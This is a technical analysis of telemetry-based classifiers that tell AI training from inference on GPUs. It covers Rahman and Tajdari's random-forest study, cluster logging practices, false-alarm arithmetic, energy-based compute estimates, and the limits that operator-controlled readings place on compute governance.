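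Rahman and Tajdari propose the two-stage classifier for actual use. It first decides whether a job is AI, then whether it is training. This avoids a mistake that a single forest with three classes can make. If the single forest scored a window 0.35 for training, 0.25 for inference and 0.40 for other work, it would choose other work, even though the two AI classes total 0.60. With the same scores, the two-stage classifier would choose AI and then training.

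However, the second forest learns only from training and inference jobs. If a physics simulation gets past the first stage, the second will wrongly label it as one or the other.

The first stage uses all the features. The second drops the mean, minimum, maximum, range and percentiles of memory, power and clock readings. Taken literally, that list leaves the following:

| Signal | What the second stage loses | What it keeps |
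|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Level in watts | Spread, autocorrelation, regular cycles |
| Memory used | Level in megabytes | Slope, growth at the start, autocorrelation |
| SM clock | Level in MHz | Variation |
| Memory clock | Level in MHz | Variation, of which there is usually none |
| GPU utilization | Nothing | Level, idle share, switches between busy and idle |
| Memory utilization | Unclear | At least its variation |
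| Temperature and PCIe traffic | Nothing | Level and variation |

This design suggests that Rahman and Tajdari think watts and megabytes reveal more about the model and the card than about whether the job is training. The memory clock would add almost nothing to the second decision, and memory used would matter mainly while a job starts, since it is usually flat afterwards. The GPU utilization level is safer to keep, because 80% means the same share of time on every card. Keeping the temperature level would be odd, because it depends heavily on the room and the GPU's position, so the list may just be incomplete.

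The second stage may also be able to recover some of the dropped levels from other features. One of the 166 features is power divided by utilization. For a GPU at 100% utilization, this is power divided by 100, so a threshold on the ratio works as a threshold on watts. Standard deviation also isn't on the list of dropped features, and dividing it by the relative spread gives the mean. In the invented ten-second job from the first section, 160 W divided by 0.31 is about 520 W. A forest can only approximate this division, and the division fails for flat signals.

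None of this is a removal test, because the second stage drops some features of several signals at once and keeps other features of the same signals. Rahman and Tajdari chose this to prevent overfitting and make jobs harder to disguise. They don't report separate scores for the two stages, or how the second stage performs with the levels put back. The 98.2% seems to come from a single forest that used all 166 features, so it isn't evidence that shape features alone are enough at one reading a second.

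Gargiulo and Kulp's results with a much faster probe suggest that levels aren't essential even for deciding whether a job is AI, if the readings are detailed enough.

Slow patterns seem to matter little in Rahman and Tajdari's results. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows, 98.8% with ten-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. Five readings are too few to calculate autocorrelation at lags of 5, 10 or 20 seconds, three of the five lags they use, or to establish a regular cycle longer than a couple of seconds. Levels and short-term variation must therefore be enough to classify nearly all of the five-second windows. One possible exception is memory growth over the first 30 seconds, which can't be measured within five seconds. If every window included that measurement from the start of its run, even the shortest windows had some longer history.

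### Combinations of signals

Logistic regression was 89.8% accurate, making about 2,700 errors on the 26,496 windows, compared with about 470 for the random forest. XGBoost, which also uses trees, was nearly as accurate as the forest, at 98.1%. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that the forest uses interactions between features, such as that between the relative spread of power and the slope of memory use.

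Some of the interactions may reflect the hardware more than training. A draw of 300 W is close to full load for some desktop cards and a light load for a B200. A tree can split on the memory clock, which mostly identifies the card, then apply a different power threshold on each branch. Logistic regression can only shift its power threshold linearly with the memory clock, which is unlikely to suit all nine cards. Comparing the two methods on one GPU model at a time would show how much of the gap comes from differences between cards.

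Logistic regression also had some combinations available already, because Rahman and Tajdari built them into the features. One is the correlation between power and memory:

r = covariance of power and memory / (standard deviation of power × standard deviation of memory)

Suppose that during a training job's optimizer update, power falls from 600 W to 450 W while memory utilization rises from 40% to 80%. Because they move in opposite directions, their correlation r is −1. When a chat service runs out of requests, power and memory utilization fall together, so r is +1. You can't see this difference from either signal alone, because power dips in both jobs.

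Real readings would rarely be this clear. An optimizer update usually takes a small fraction of a second, so with one reading a second, the correlation would mostly reflect longer pauses, which training jobs also have. Rahman and Tajdari also don't specify which memory counter they used. If it was memory used, the correlation would be undefined for most steady jobs because their memory use doesn't change.

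The other addition is *cumulative energy*, the sum of power over time. With one reading a second, a 30-second window gives

energy = (P1 + P2 + … + P30) × 1 second = 30 seconds × mean power

Over a window of fixed length, cumulative energy is mean power multiplied by a constant. For example, a job that averages 600 W over 30 seconds uses 18,000 joules. Cumulative energy therefore adds nothing for a classifier that already has mean power. If the second stage keeps cumulative energy as a feature, it can recover the power level from it.

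Energy totaled from the start of the job would be a different feature, but it would also depend on how long the job had been running. In a collection of short test runs, run length may depend on how the researchers wrote each script, so the classifier could learn run length instead of the kind of job.

Rahman and Tajdari introduced the feature because training uses more energy per token than inference. As with mean power, however, that comparison requires knowing the number of tokens.

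### Arithmetic intensity and the 286 settings

Training and inference have the same arithmetic intensity (calculations per byte of memory traffic) in the matrix multiplications that dominate both. Training does more calculation, but it also moves more data in the same proportion.

NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* derives the intensity of multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix, with two bytes per number:

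arithmetic intensity = MNK / (MK + NK + MN)

The formula gives the same answer whichever way the three sizes are assigned to M, N and K. In one layer of a network, the sizes are the number of inputs, the number of outputs and the batch size. NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* lists three multiplications for training such a layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. All three use the same sizes in different roles, so they have the same intensity, meaning calculations per byte. Inference performs only the forward multiplication, so its intensity is the same as training's at the same batch size.

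The optimizer update does lower the average intensity of training, because it moves 28 bytes per parameter for about a dozen operations. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a batch of 4,096 rows, and add the update to the three multiplications:

| Work on the layer | Batch | Calculations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | 4,096 | 1,365 |
| Full training step | 4,096 | 535 |
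| Forward pass only | about 720 | 535 |

Intensity easily separates training from inference when both use the same batch size. But an operator doesn't know the batch size, and an inference job with a batch of about 720 has the same intensity as the training job.

Rahman and Tajdari measured this overlap on an H100 by running 286 non-training settings and comparing them with a range of training jobs:

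| Non-training work | Settings | How it compares with training |
|---|---|---|
| Language models reading prompts | 115 | Almost identical intensity with 32-bit numbers |
| ResNet image classifiers | 95 | Enter the training range as batches grow |
| Language models generating tokens | 30 | Stay memory-bound |
| Vision transformers (another kind of image model) | 19 | Enter the range even with one image |
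| Models with other number formats | 18 | Intensity shifts with the format |
| ResNet-50 with only the forward pass | 9 | The closest to training in what it computes |

Of the 286 settings, 101 (35%) fell within the training range. If none of those were token-generation settings, the share among the other settings was 39%. The training jobs used 32-bit numbers. The range would be different for the 16-bit training common with large models, because halving the size of each number doubles the intensity of a matrix multiplication.

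NVML doesn't measure arithmetic intensity, so Rahman and Tajdari use mean power and mean utilization to recognize jobs that work the GPU the way training does. They then use variation over time to separate jobs with similar averages. A classifier that used only the averages would likely label a lot of large-batch inference as training.

WorkloadTruth, an open-source tool based on the paper's idea, uses similar rules. It treats average GPU utilization of at least 65%, steady utilization, steady power and growing memory use as signs of training. A large batch-inference job could easily show the first three signs, while memory use in an ordinary PyTorch training job may stop growing after the first few steps. The tool classified all of its ordinary test traces correctly, but those traces were simulated, so they are weak evidence of how well it would classify real jobs.

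Rahman and Tajdari's sweep makes thresholds on power or utilization alone look unreliable. They also conclude from the overlap that a classifier has to use changes over time, which goes further than their evidence. Two jobs with the same arithmetic intensity can still differ in memory used, PCIe traffic or power, so a combination of levels might separate many of them. Rahman and Tajdari don't report running their classifier on the 101 overlapping settings, which would have tested whether variation over time resolves the ambiguity.

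### What the paper can't show about individual signals

Rahman and Tajdari mention an XGBoost analysis of feature importance, but the chart they cite for it shows detection rates for different kinds of disguised training. The paper contains no ranking of the nine signals or the 166 features.

The paper's comments about what the classifier relies on also need some caution. The paper says the classifier recognizes the traffic that training creates over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same server, and it names tensor-core activity as important for deciding whether a job is AI. None of the nine signals measures either one, and elsewhere the paper lists both among the extra DCGM counters that could improve the classifier. The classifier might have detected indirect effects of both, such as power falling while GPUs exchange data.

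The PCIe counters would show exchanges between GPUs mainly on machines without NVLink, such as those with two RTX 5090s. Otherwise they mostly show data arriving from the CPU, and the amount depends heavily on the kind of model. A batch of 256 images, each 224 pixels square with three 32-bit color values per pixel, takes 154 MB. A batch of 32 text sequences of 1,000 tokens takes about 0.25 MB at eight bytes per token. PCIe traffic could therefore be useful for detecting image training but nearly useless for detecting language model training.

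The description of the features is incomplete too. Summary statistics and autocorrelations account for 132 of the 166, and the paper names only about 13 of the remaining 34. The description of the experiments lists 162 workloads, but the counts by category add up to 152 in one passage and 149 in a table. These discrepancies probably don't change the accuracy much, but they make the work harder to reproduce.

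### Scores on unseen GPU models

Kimpson notes that a classifier built from labelled examples must work on chips it wasn't trained on. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by holding out each of nine GPU models in turn and training on the other eight. Accuracy on the held-out model was 100% for every model except the B200, where it was 99.8%, although the paper's text gives 99.4%.

These scores are surprisingly high. On the 80 GB H100, a classifier trained on data from the other eight GPU models scored 100%, while one trained only on data from that H100 scored 99.4%. This is probably because the eight models supply many more examples, including the same workloads that ran on the ninth. Recognizing a BERT job on an H100 is much easier if the training data includes the same job on an H200.

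Many of the cards are also similar. The two A100 versions differ mainly in memory, and the two H100 versions and the H200 belong to the same generation. The laptop RTX 4050 is a better test because it was the only card of its generation and had the least memory. The classifier still scored 100% on it, but its workloads may also have run on other cards. A stricter test would hold out the GPU model and the workload together.

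Classifiers trained on a single card did less well. Those trained on one data-center GPU stayed above 90% accuracy on other data-center GPUs, but those trained on one consumer card often scored below 50% on data-center GPUs. A likely cause is that they learned power and memory thresholds that don't apply to bigger cards. Data from a 6 GB laptop GPU, for instance, includes no jobs that use 60 GB. An operator with several kinds of GPU would need examples from most of them.

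### Jobs and data still missing

The collection lacks multi-user inference servers, which handle much commercial inference. It also lacks data-processing jobs, training across more than one server, and hardware from other manufacturers. The largest models that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters.

Model size may also have made the classifier's accuracy misleading. In the last round of experiments, the researchers added more inference runs with language models of the same size as those in the training runs, which suggests that model sizes had previously differed between the two classes. If training jobs tend to use larger models, a classifier can do well by recognizing large models, and memory used will look more informative about training than it is. The paper doesn't show whether the added runs fully corrected the imbalance.

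The June 2026 paper appears to be the latest version. Rahman and Tajdari published the source code for the workloads but, according to WorkloadTruth's documentation, not the trained classifier or the readings. Rahman has since proposed a follow-up on Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. The follow-up would record six RTX 3090s with external sensors, including a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors.

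Publishing the readings would be more useful for comparing the nine NVML signals, because anyone could then run the missing removal tests. Without the readings, another team would have to repeat the runs, which took about 117 GPU-hours in total, equivalent to less than 15 hours on one eight-GPU server.

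## What operators already log and which governance questions it answers

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reads nine counters once a second. Common monitoring software already collects all nine, but usually only every 10 or 30 seconds, and some sites eventually delete all but a short summary. Telling training from inference probably requires once-a-second readings, but averages are enough to find idle GPUs or estimate how much computation a job did.

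### What sites record

Li, Samsi and colleagues compare clusters with very different logs in *Interpretable Analysis of Production GPU Clusters Monitoring Data via Association Rule Mining*. MIT reads utilization, memory and power from SuperCloud's GPUs every 100 milliseconds, or 600 times a minute. Philly, a Microsoft cluster with about 2,500 GPUs, recorded GPU utilization once a minute, along with CPU utilization and server memory.

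Perlmutter falls in between, with DCGM readings every ten seconds. They include tensor-core and floating-point activity, which SuperCloud doesn't log. Each reading carries a node and GPU number but no job number, so Cankur and colleagues had to match the timestamps with records from Slurm, the job scheduler. An operator who keeps the telemetry but deletes the scheduler's records can't tell where one job ends and the next begins.

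Indiana University keeps no time series at all. Weakley, Michael and colleagues, in *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, describe a script that runs when a job ends and asks NVML for the GPU's own record of each process: how long it ran, the share of that time the GPU was active, and the most memory it used. The script saves the answers in Slurm's database. To get one figure per job, the university calculates

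job utilization = sum of (process utilization × process time) / (number of GPUs × job time)

If a job holds two GPUs for 1,000 seconds and its only process keeps one of them 50% busy for 800 seconds, the job's utilization is 20%. A job that keeps both GPUs 20% busy throughout gets the same figure.

Princeton University's monitoring tool, Jobstats, stores 17 CPU and GPU metrics per job. Princeton's *Generating Job Summaries* recommends keeping the detailed data for several months or longer, then reducing it to utilization and memory use. An example configuration in Princeton's *jobstats command* keeps the detailed data for 365 days, and another Princeton example takes a reading every 30 seconds. One sample summary describes a job that ran for about 14 hours on one GPU, with 98.6% utilization and 83 of 86 GB of memory in use. Training, a large batch of inference or a simulation could all produce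 those numbers.

| Cluster or tool | GPU readings | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| SuperCloud | Utilization, memory, power, temperature | 100 ms |
| Perlmutter | DCGM counters, including tensor-core activity | 10 s |
| Jobstats (example settings) | Utilization, memory, power and others | 30 s |
| Philly | Utilization | 1 minute |
| Indiana University | Utilization and peak memory of each process | Once, at the end of the job |

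These sites may log more than most. Weakley and colleagues estimate that their survey of monitoring practice reached over 300 institutions, but only 11 replied. Eight of them tracked GPU utilization, mostly with their own scripts built on NVML and nvidia-smi, and just one used DCGM.

Default settings now include more counters. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, the standard configuration of DCGM Exporter, NVIDIA's tool for passing DCGM readings to a monitoring database, includes all nine of Rahman and Tajdari's counters, plus total energy, NVLink traffic, tensor-core activity and device-memory activity. SM activity and the separate counters for 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic are off by default. Some counters will still be missing on some GPUs or under some permission settings.

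The default interval is the main obstacle. DCGM Exporter collects readings every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter*. NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* calls that too infrequent for detailed benchmarking and sets the interval to 33 milliseconds instead. Omnia's default is ten seconds. An operator could collect readings every second by changing one setting, but nine signals from 10,000 GPUs would then produce about 7.8 billion readings a day, compared with 260 million at 30-second intervals.

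### What a cloud provider may not see

The staff of a research cluster run the software on its servers, but a cloud provider often rents out virtual machines, which a program called a *hypervisor* creates by dividing up a server. The hypervisor can assign an entire GPU to a customer's virtual machine, which is called *pass-through*. According to NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance*, the provider then can't monitor that GPU from the hypervisor, and only software inside the customer's virtual machine can.

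Confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work so that the provider can't read it, divides the metrics in a similar way. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists GPU utilization among the metrics from inside the customer's machine, and device health and firmware among the provider's.

The provider may still be able to read power draw through the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor in many servers that monitors the hardware independently of the main operating system. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes power-management software that collects power and performance telemetry through this controller on DGX servers, including H100 and H200 models.

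Providers that run the scheduler for their customers see much more. CoreWeave's *Slurm Job Metrics* describes a dashboard that lists each job's active GPUs and estimates its efficiency from how often a node has a GPU below 50% utilization. Whether a cloud provider has the telemetry therefore depends on the service, even within one company.

### What averaging destroys

Suppose one job alternates between 300 W and 600 W every half second, a second job does the same every five minutes, and a third draws a steady 450 W. All three run for an hour.

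| What the log keeps | Half-second switches | Five-minute switches | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous readings every 100 ms | 300 and 600 W | 300 and 600 W | 450 W |
| One-second averages | 450 W | 300 and 600 W | 450 W |
| One-minute averages | 450 W | 300 and 600 W | 450 W |
| Average over the job | 450 W | 450 W | 450 W |

Averaging over a minute makes the half-second job look identical to the steady one. Averaging over one second, the H100's default, has the same effect because each second contains one complete cycle. All three jobs use 450 watt-hours.

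For any job, the variation divides neatly into a part that one-minute averages preserve and a part that they lose:

total variance = variance of the one-minute means + average variance within each minute

The total variance is 22,500 W² for both alternating jobs. The half-second job's variance disappears from the log because it all occurs within individual minutes, while the five-minute job's remains because it all occurs between minutes.

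Infrequent readings lose different information from averages. A monitor that polls an A100 every 30 seconds gets a 25-millisecond sample each time. Unless the polling is synchronized with the half-second job, about half of an hour's 120 samples will be near 300 W and half near 600 W. The log shows that the power varies and by how much, but not how fast it alternates. An H100 polled at the same rate would return 450 W every time. Two operators with identical settings could keep different information because their GPUs differ.

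| Feature | One-minute averages | One average per job |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Kept | Kept, if the log includes power and duration |
| Mean memory used | Kept | Kept |
| Mean GPU utilization | Kept | Kept |
| Evaluation pauses of several minutes | Kept | Lost |
| Brief memory peaks | Lost | Lost, unless the GPU records the maximum |
| Memory growth in the first seconds | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Spread within a minute | Lost | Lost |
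| One-second training cycle | Lost | Lost |
| Power and memory utilization moving together | Slow changes only | Lost |

An operator can keep much of the lost information with little storage by calculating a few more numbers before deleting the raw readings. Recording the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of nine signals once a minute produces about 52,000 numbers per GPU per day, while keeping every one-second reading produces 15 times as many. The standard deviation would separate the half-second job from the steady one on an A100, though on an H100 the monitor would have to request instantaneous power.

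### Matching the signals to the questions

| Question | Most useful signals | Slowest log likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Is the GPU in use? | GPU utilization or power | One average per job |
| Is it AI work? | Type of arithmetic, power, memory used | One-minute averages, with profiling counters |
| Is it training? | Changes in power, utilization and memory | About one reading per second |
| Which known architecture is it? | Memory used, utilization, power | Possibly one-minute averages |
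| How much computation did it do? | Energy, duration, GPU model | One average per job |

Indiana's end-of-job records are enough to find unused GPUs. Of 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs, 53% never used them. Average utilization was 11% across all these jobs and 26% among those that used a GPU. Memory use would be a worse guide because idle inference servers keep memory allocated.

DCGM Exporter reports tensor-core activity by default, but this signal alone is an unreliable sign of AI work. On Perlmutter, 21,165 jobs used the tensor cores, and 13,721 of them also used 64-bit arithmetic, which deep learning rarely needs. Many of those 13,721 jobs were probably simulations. The counter for 64-bit arithmetic would help identify them, but DCGM Exporter leaves it off by default.

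A panel at Indiana answered this question without telemetry, by examining the names of 645 programs and researchers' descriptions of their projects. It judged that 53% of the programs were AI work, and these accounted for 63% of the running time. Program names alone might not have been enough, because 99% of the AI runs were Python programs. A cloud provider usually has neither the names nor the descriptions.

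For training, the best evidence comes from readings taken once a second. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier with different window lengths, but did not vary how often it read the counters. At its default interval, DCGM Exporter takes four readings in a two-minute window. Average memory and power might still be enough to tell many jobs apart, particularly if the operator knows the customer's usual work, but that would need a separate test.

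Slower logging may interfere less with identifying a network's architecture. A log of one-minute averages gives 100 means for a 100-minute job, and means are among the summaries that Weiss and colleagues used to identify networks. However, leakage between GPUs of the same job probably inflated their scores. For governance, knowing the architecture is mostly useful for checking what a customer has declared.

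### False alarms on 10,000 GPUs

A classifier's value as an alarm depends on how common training is. Rahman and Tajdari report 98.9% recall and a 3.06% false-positive rate. The table applies both to one window from each of 10,000 GPUs:

| GPUs that are training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 5% | 495 | 291 | 63% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
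| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

Every row uses the same classifier. Only about half of the windows in Rahman and Tajdari's data came from training, so their 97.4% precision fits the top row and is a poor guide to a data center that mostly serves chatbots. The lower rows may overstate precision, because the false-positive rate for inference alone could be around 4.7%. In a fleet where everything else is inference, 53% of flags would then be correct with 5% training, and 18% with 1%.

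Watching for longer greatly reduces false alarms if the classifier's errors are independent. Each GPU produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day, so if 1% of 10,000 GPUs are training, the other 9,900 would produce about 870,000 false flags daily. Requiring three flagged windows in a row would cut this to around 800 false alarms, and requiring five would cut it to fewer than one. The classifier would still flag every window in a given run of five training windows 95% of the time, and a job that trains for hours contains many such runs.

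Errors are independent when they come from chance events, such as a lull in requests that looks like a data-loading pause, but they persist when the job itself resembles training. For example, a service that processes documents in large, regular batches may look like training in every window. If half of the 3.06% comes from jobs that the classifier always gets wrong, about 150 GPUs would stay flagged however long the operator watched. With 1% of GPUs training, at most about 40% of flags would be correct.

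Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did worse on workloads it hadn't seen, which is some reason to expect persistent errors. An operator can check for them by counting errors per program rather than per window.

Grouping GPUs by customer also helps separate correct flags from false ones. If the 100 training GPUs all belong to one job, 99 of those 100 neighboring GPUs are flagged, while flags elsewhere are scattered at about 3 in 100. But a large inference service runs the same program on every GPU, so its false flags would also be clustered.

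A provider can raise the base rate before running the classifier by using billing records to select the largest rentals. The largest training runs need thousands of closely connected GPUs for weeks, and few customers rent that many. If half of the GPUs in these rentals are training, the top row of the table applies. The false flags are then few enough for the provider to ask each customer about its work, although this is slower and more awkward than reading a counter.

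### How much computation a job did

Reporting rules usually set a threshold on total computation, such as the 10^26 operations in the former US executive order. The simplest check uses only the number of chips and the length of the rental, without any telemetry. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them would need 371 days at full speed to reach 10^26. The order also counted integer operations, and an A100 runs 8-bit integer operations twice as fast, which halves the minimum to about six months. A customer who rented 10,000 A100s for a month therefore can't have crossed the threshold on those machines, whatever the job was.

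Energy gives a closer estimate. A 2026 experiment on two V100s estimated the operations in 88 language-model training jobs from power, device-memory activity and NVLink traffic. PyTorch supplied the true totals by counting operations from the sizes of the matrices. In its simplest form, the estimate was

operations = (energy above idle − overhead power × duration) / energy per operation

Suppose the two GPUs together draw 400 W above idle for an hour, using 1.44 million joules. If overhead accounts for 40 W, about 1.3 million joules remain. At 5 joules per trillion operations, the job performed about 2.6 × 10^17 operations.

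The experimenter fitted the constants on two-thirds of the jobs and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits:

| Signals | Method | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Power, memory activity, NVLink traffic | Linear formula | 15.1% |
| Power, memory activity | Linear formula | 15.1% |
| Power | Linear formula | 12.9% |
| All three | Small neural network | 10.4% |

This test removes signals to answer a different question, and power alone worked best, at least in the linear formula. Memory activity and traffic probably rose and fell with power across these jobs, so adding them mostly gave the formula more ways to fit noise. The neural network with all three signals did better, but the comparison doesn't include one with power alone.

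The power-only formula uses just total energy and duration. A log of average power for each job would therefore be enough, but Indiana's records and Princeton's long-term summaries both leave out power.

The 10.4% median error comes from favorable conditions. All 88 jobs trained the same general kind of model in 16-bit arithmetic on the same two GPUs, with utilization above 80%. The formula would also produce an estimate for a fluid simulation or a chat service, but it would use the wrong energy per operation. Half of the errors were larger than 10.4%, so an estimate 10% below a legal threshold wouldn't show whether the job was actually below it. When the experimenter altered the jobs to distort the estimate, the median error rose to about 25%.

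*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines the worst case. Energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and a power meter measures none of these. In the invented example, a range of 4 to 6 joules per trillion operations would mean a total of between 2.2 × 10^17 and 3.2 × 10^17 operations.

They assume that an operator has declared some work, that this work really ran, and that an auditor has a perfect power meter. Undeclared computation then has to fit within the energy that the auditor can't account for:

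undeclared operations ≤ (uncertainty in declared work's energy + uncertainty in overhead) / lowest energy per operation

It also has to fit in the machine's spare time. Kimpson and colleagues express the smaller of these two limits as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. Their measurements on A100s gave a worst case of 1.16, so the meter couldn't rule out more than a full machine's worth of hidden work. (The share can exceed 1 because the chip runs some formats faster than others.)

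The 1.16 limit assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its extreme value at once, which may be impossible for a real job. Still, one schedule hid at least 0.41. The limit fell to 0.059 only with the largest set of added restrictions, which includes letting the auditor rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions.

The two results are compatible. Power is a good measure of computation for ordinary jobs of a known type, but it places only a weak limit on what a machine could have done if its operator was free to choose the job.

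### Who controls the readings

A cloud provider checking a customer is in a stronger position than an inspector checking the provider, even if both look at the same numbers. The customer can't alter the power readings that the provider takes through the server's management controller, but the provider could alter the logs it gives an inspector because it owns the hardware, the driver and the database. The same is true of developers that train in their own data centers, as they often do for the largest training runs.

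The main reasons to start with existing counters are cost and timing. Many operators already collect them, so a provider could look for unusual customers next month without new hardware. An agreement between countries would also need a shared understanding of what training looks like in telemetry, and work on that can start before secure sensors are available.

An operator with something to hide can falsify its GPU readings, and a more accurate classifier would not prevent this. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed usage log. Kimpson and colleagues add that trustworthy telemetry would require tamper-resistant ways to read the counters and verified monitoring firmware, neither of which exists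 yet.

Sending the readings to somebody else solves only part of the problem. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced an optional service that streams telemetry from customers' servers to an NVIDIA portal. The service is now generally available as Fleet Intelligence. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, it also checks a signed record of each GPU's configuration, according to NVIDIA. That check can reveal altered firmware. But the telemetry still passes through an agent on the operator's machine, and NVIDIA doesn't describe signing the utilization or power readings at their source.

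A 2026 proposal for shared open telemetry acknowledges that counters can be forged but recommends that public research clusters publish theirs, labelled with the job that produced them. It suggests starting with Alps, a Swiss machine with more than 10,000 GH200s, where researchers train Apertus, a language model with public weights and training data. Leading AI companies are unlikely to publish labels for their jobs of that size, and individual researchers can label their own jobs but can't run them at that scale.

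Such an archive would fill a gap, since Rahman and Tajdari had no training runs across more than one server. It would be most useful if it also included inference for many users and kept the raw one-second readings. Data from the GH200 might not transfer well to other GPUs, though, because that chip's instantaneous power reading also responds to the CPU. The proposal itself raises the political objection that the volunteers would be the operators nobody is worried about, and that a company might present voluntary participation as a substitute for real verification.

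Monfared and colleagues try to do without reported counters. In their method, an outside challenger sends the GPU a task with random inputs, such as a large matrix multiplication, then checks the answer and how long it took. Because the inputs are new each time, the operator can't prepare answers in advance. A GPU that is busy with another job should take longer. The challenger repeats this over many rounds and compares the average time with a limit:

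average time per round ≤ 1 / required number of rounds per second

If an idle GPU needs 2 seconds per task and the limit is 2.5 seconds, a GPU that averages 2.1 seconds passes and one that averages 3.5 fails. Another test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory by requiring a calculation over all of it, which would take noticeably longer if the data had to come from elsewhere. A challenger who filled most of the memory with such data would leave little room for a large model.

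These tasks use electricity and GPU time, so running them constantly on a working cluster would be expensive. They also have a narrower purpose than the counters. A slow answer suggests that something else is using the GPU, but training, inference and a weather simulation could all cause the same delay.
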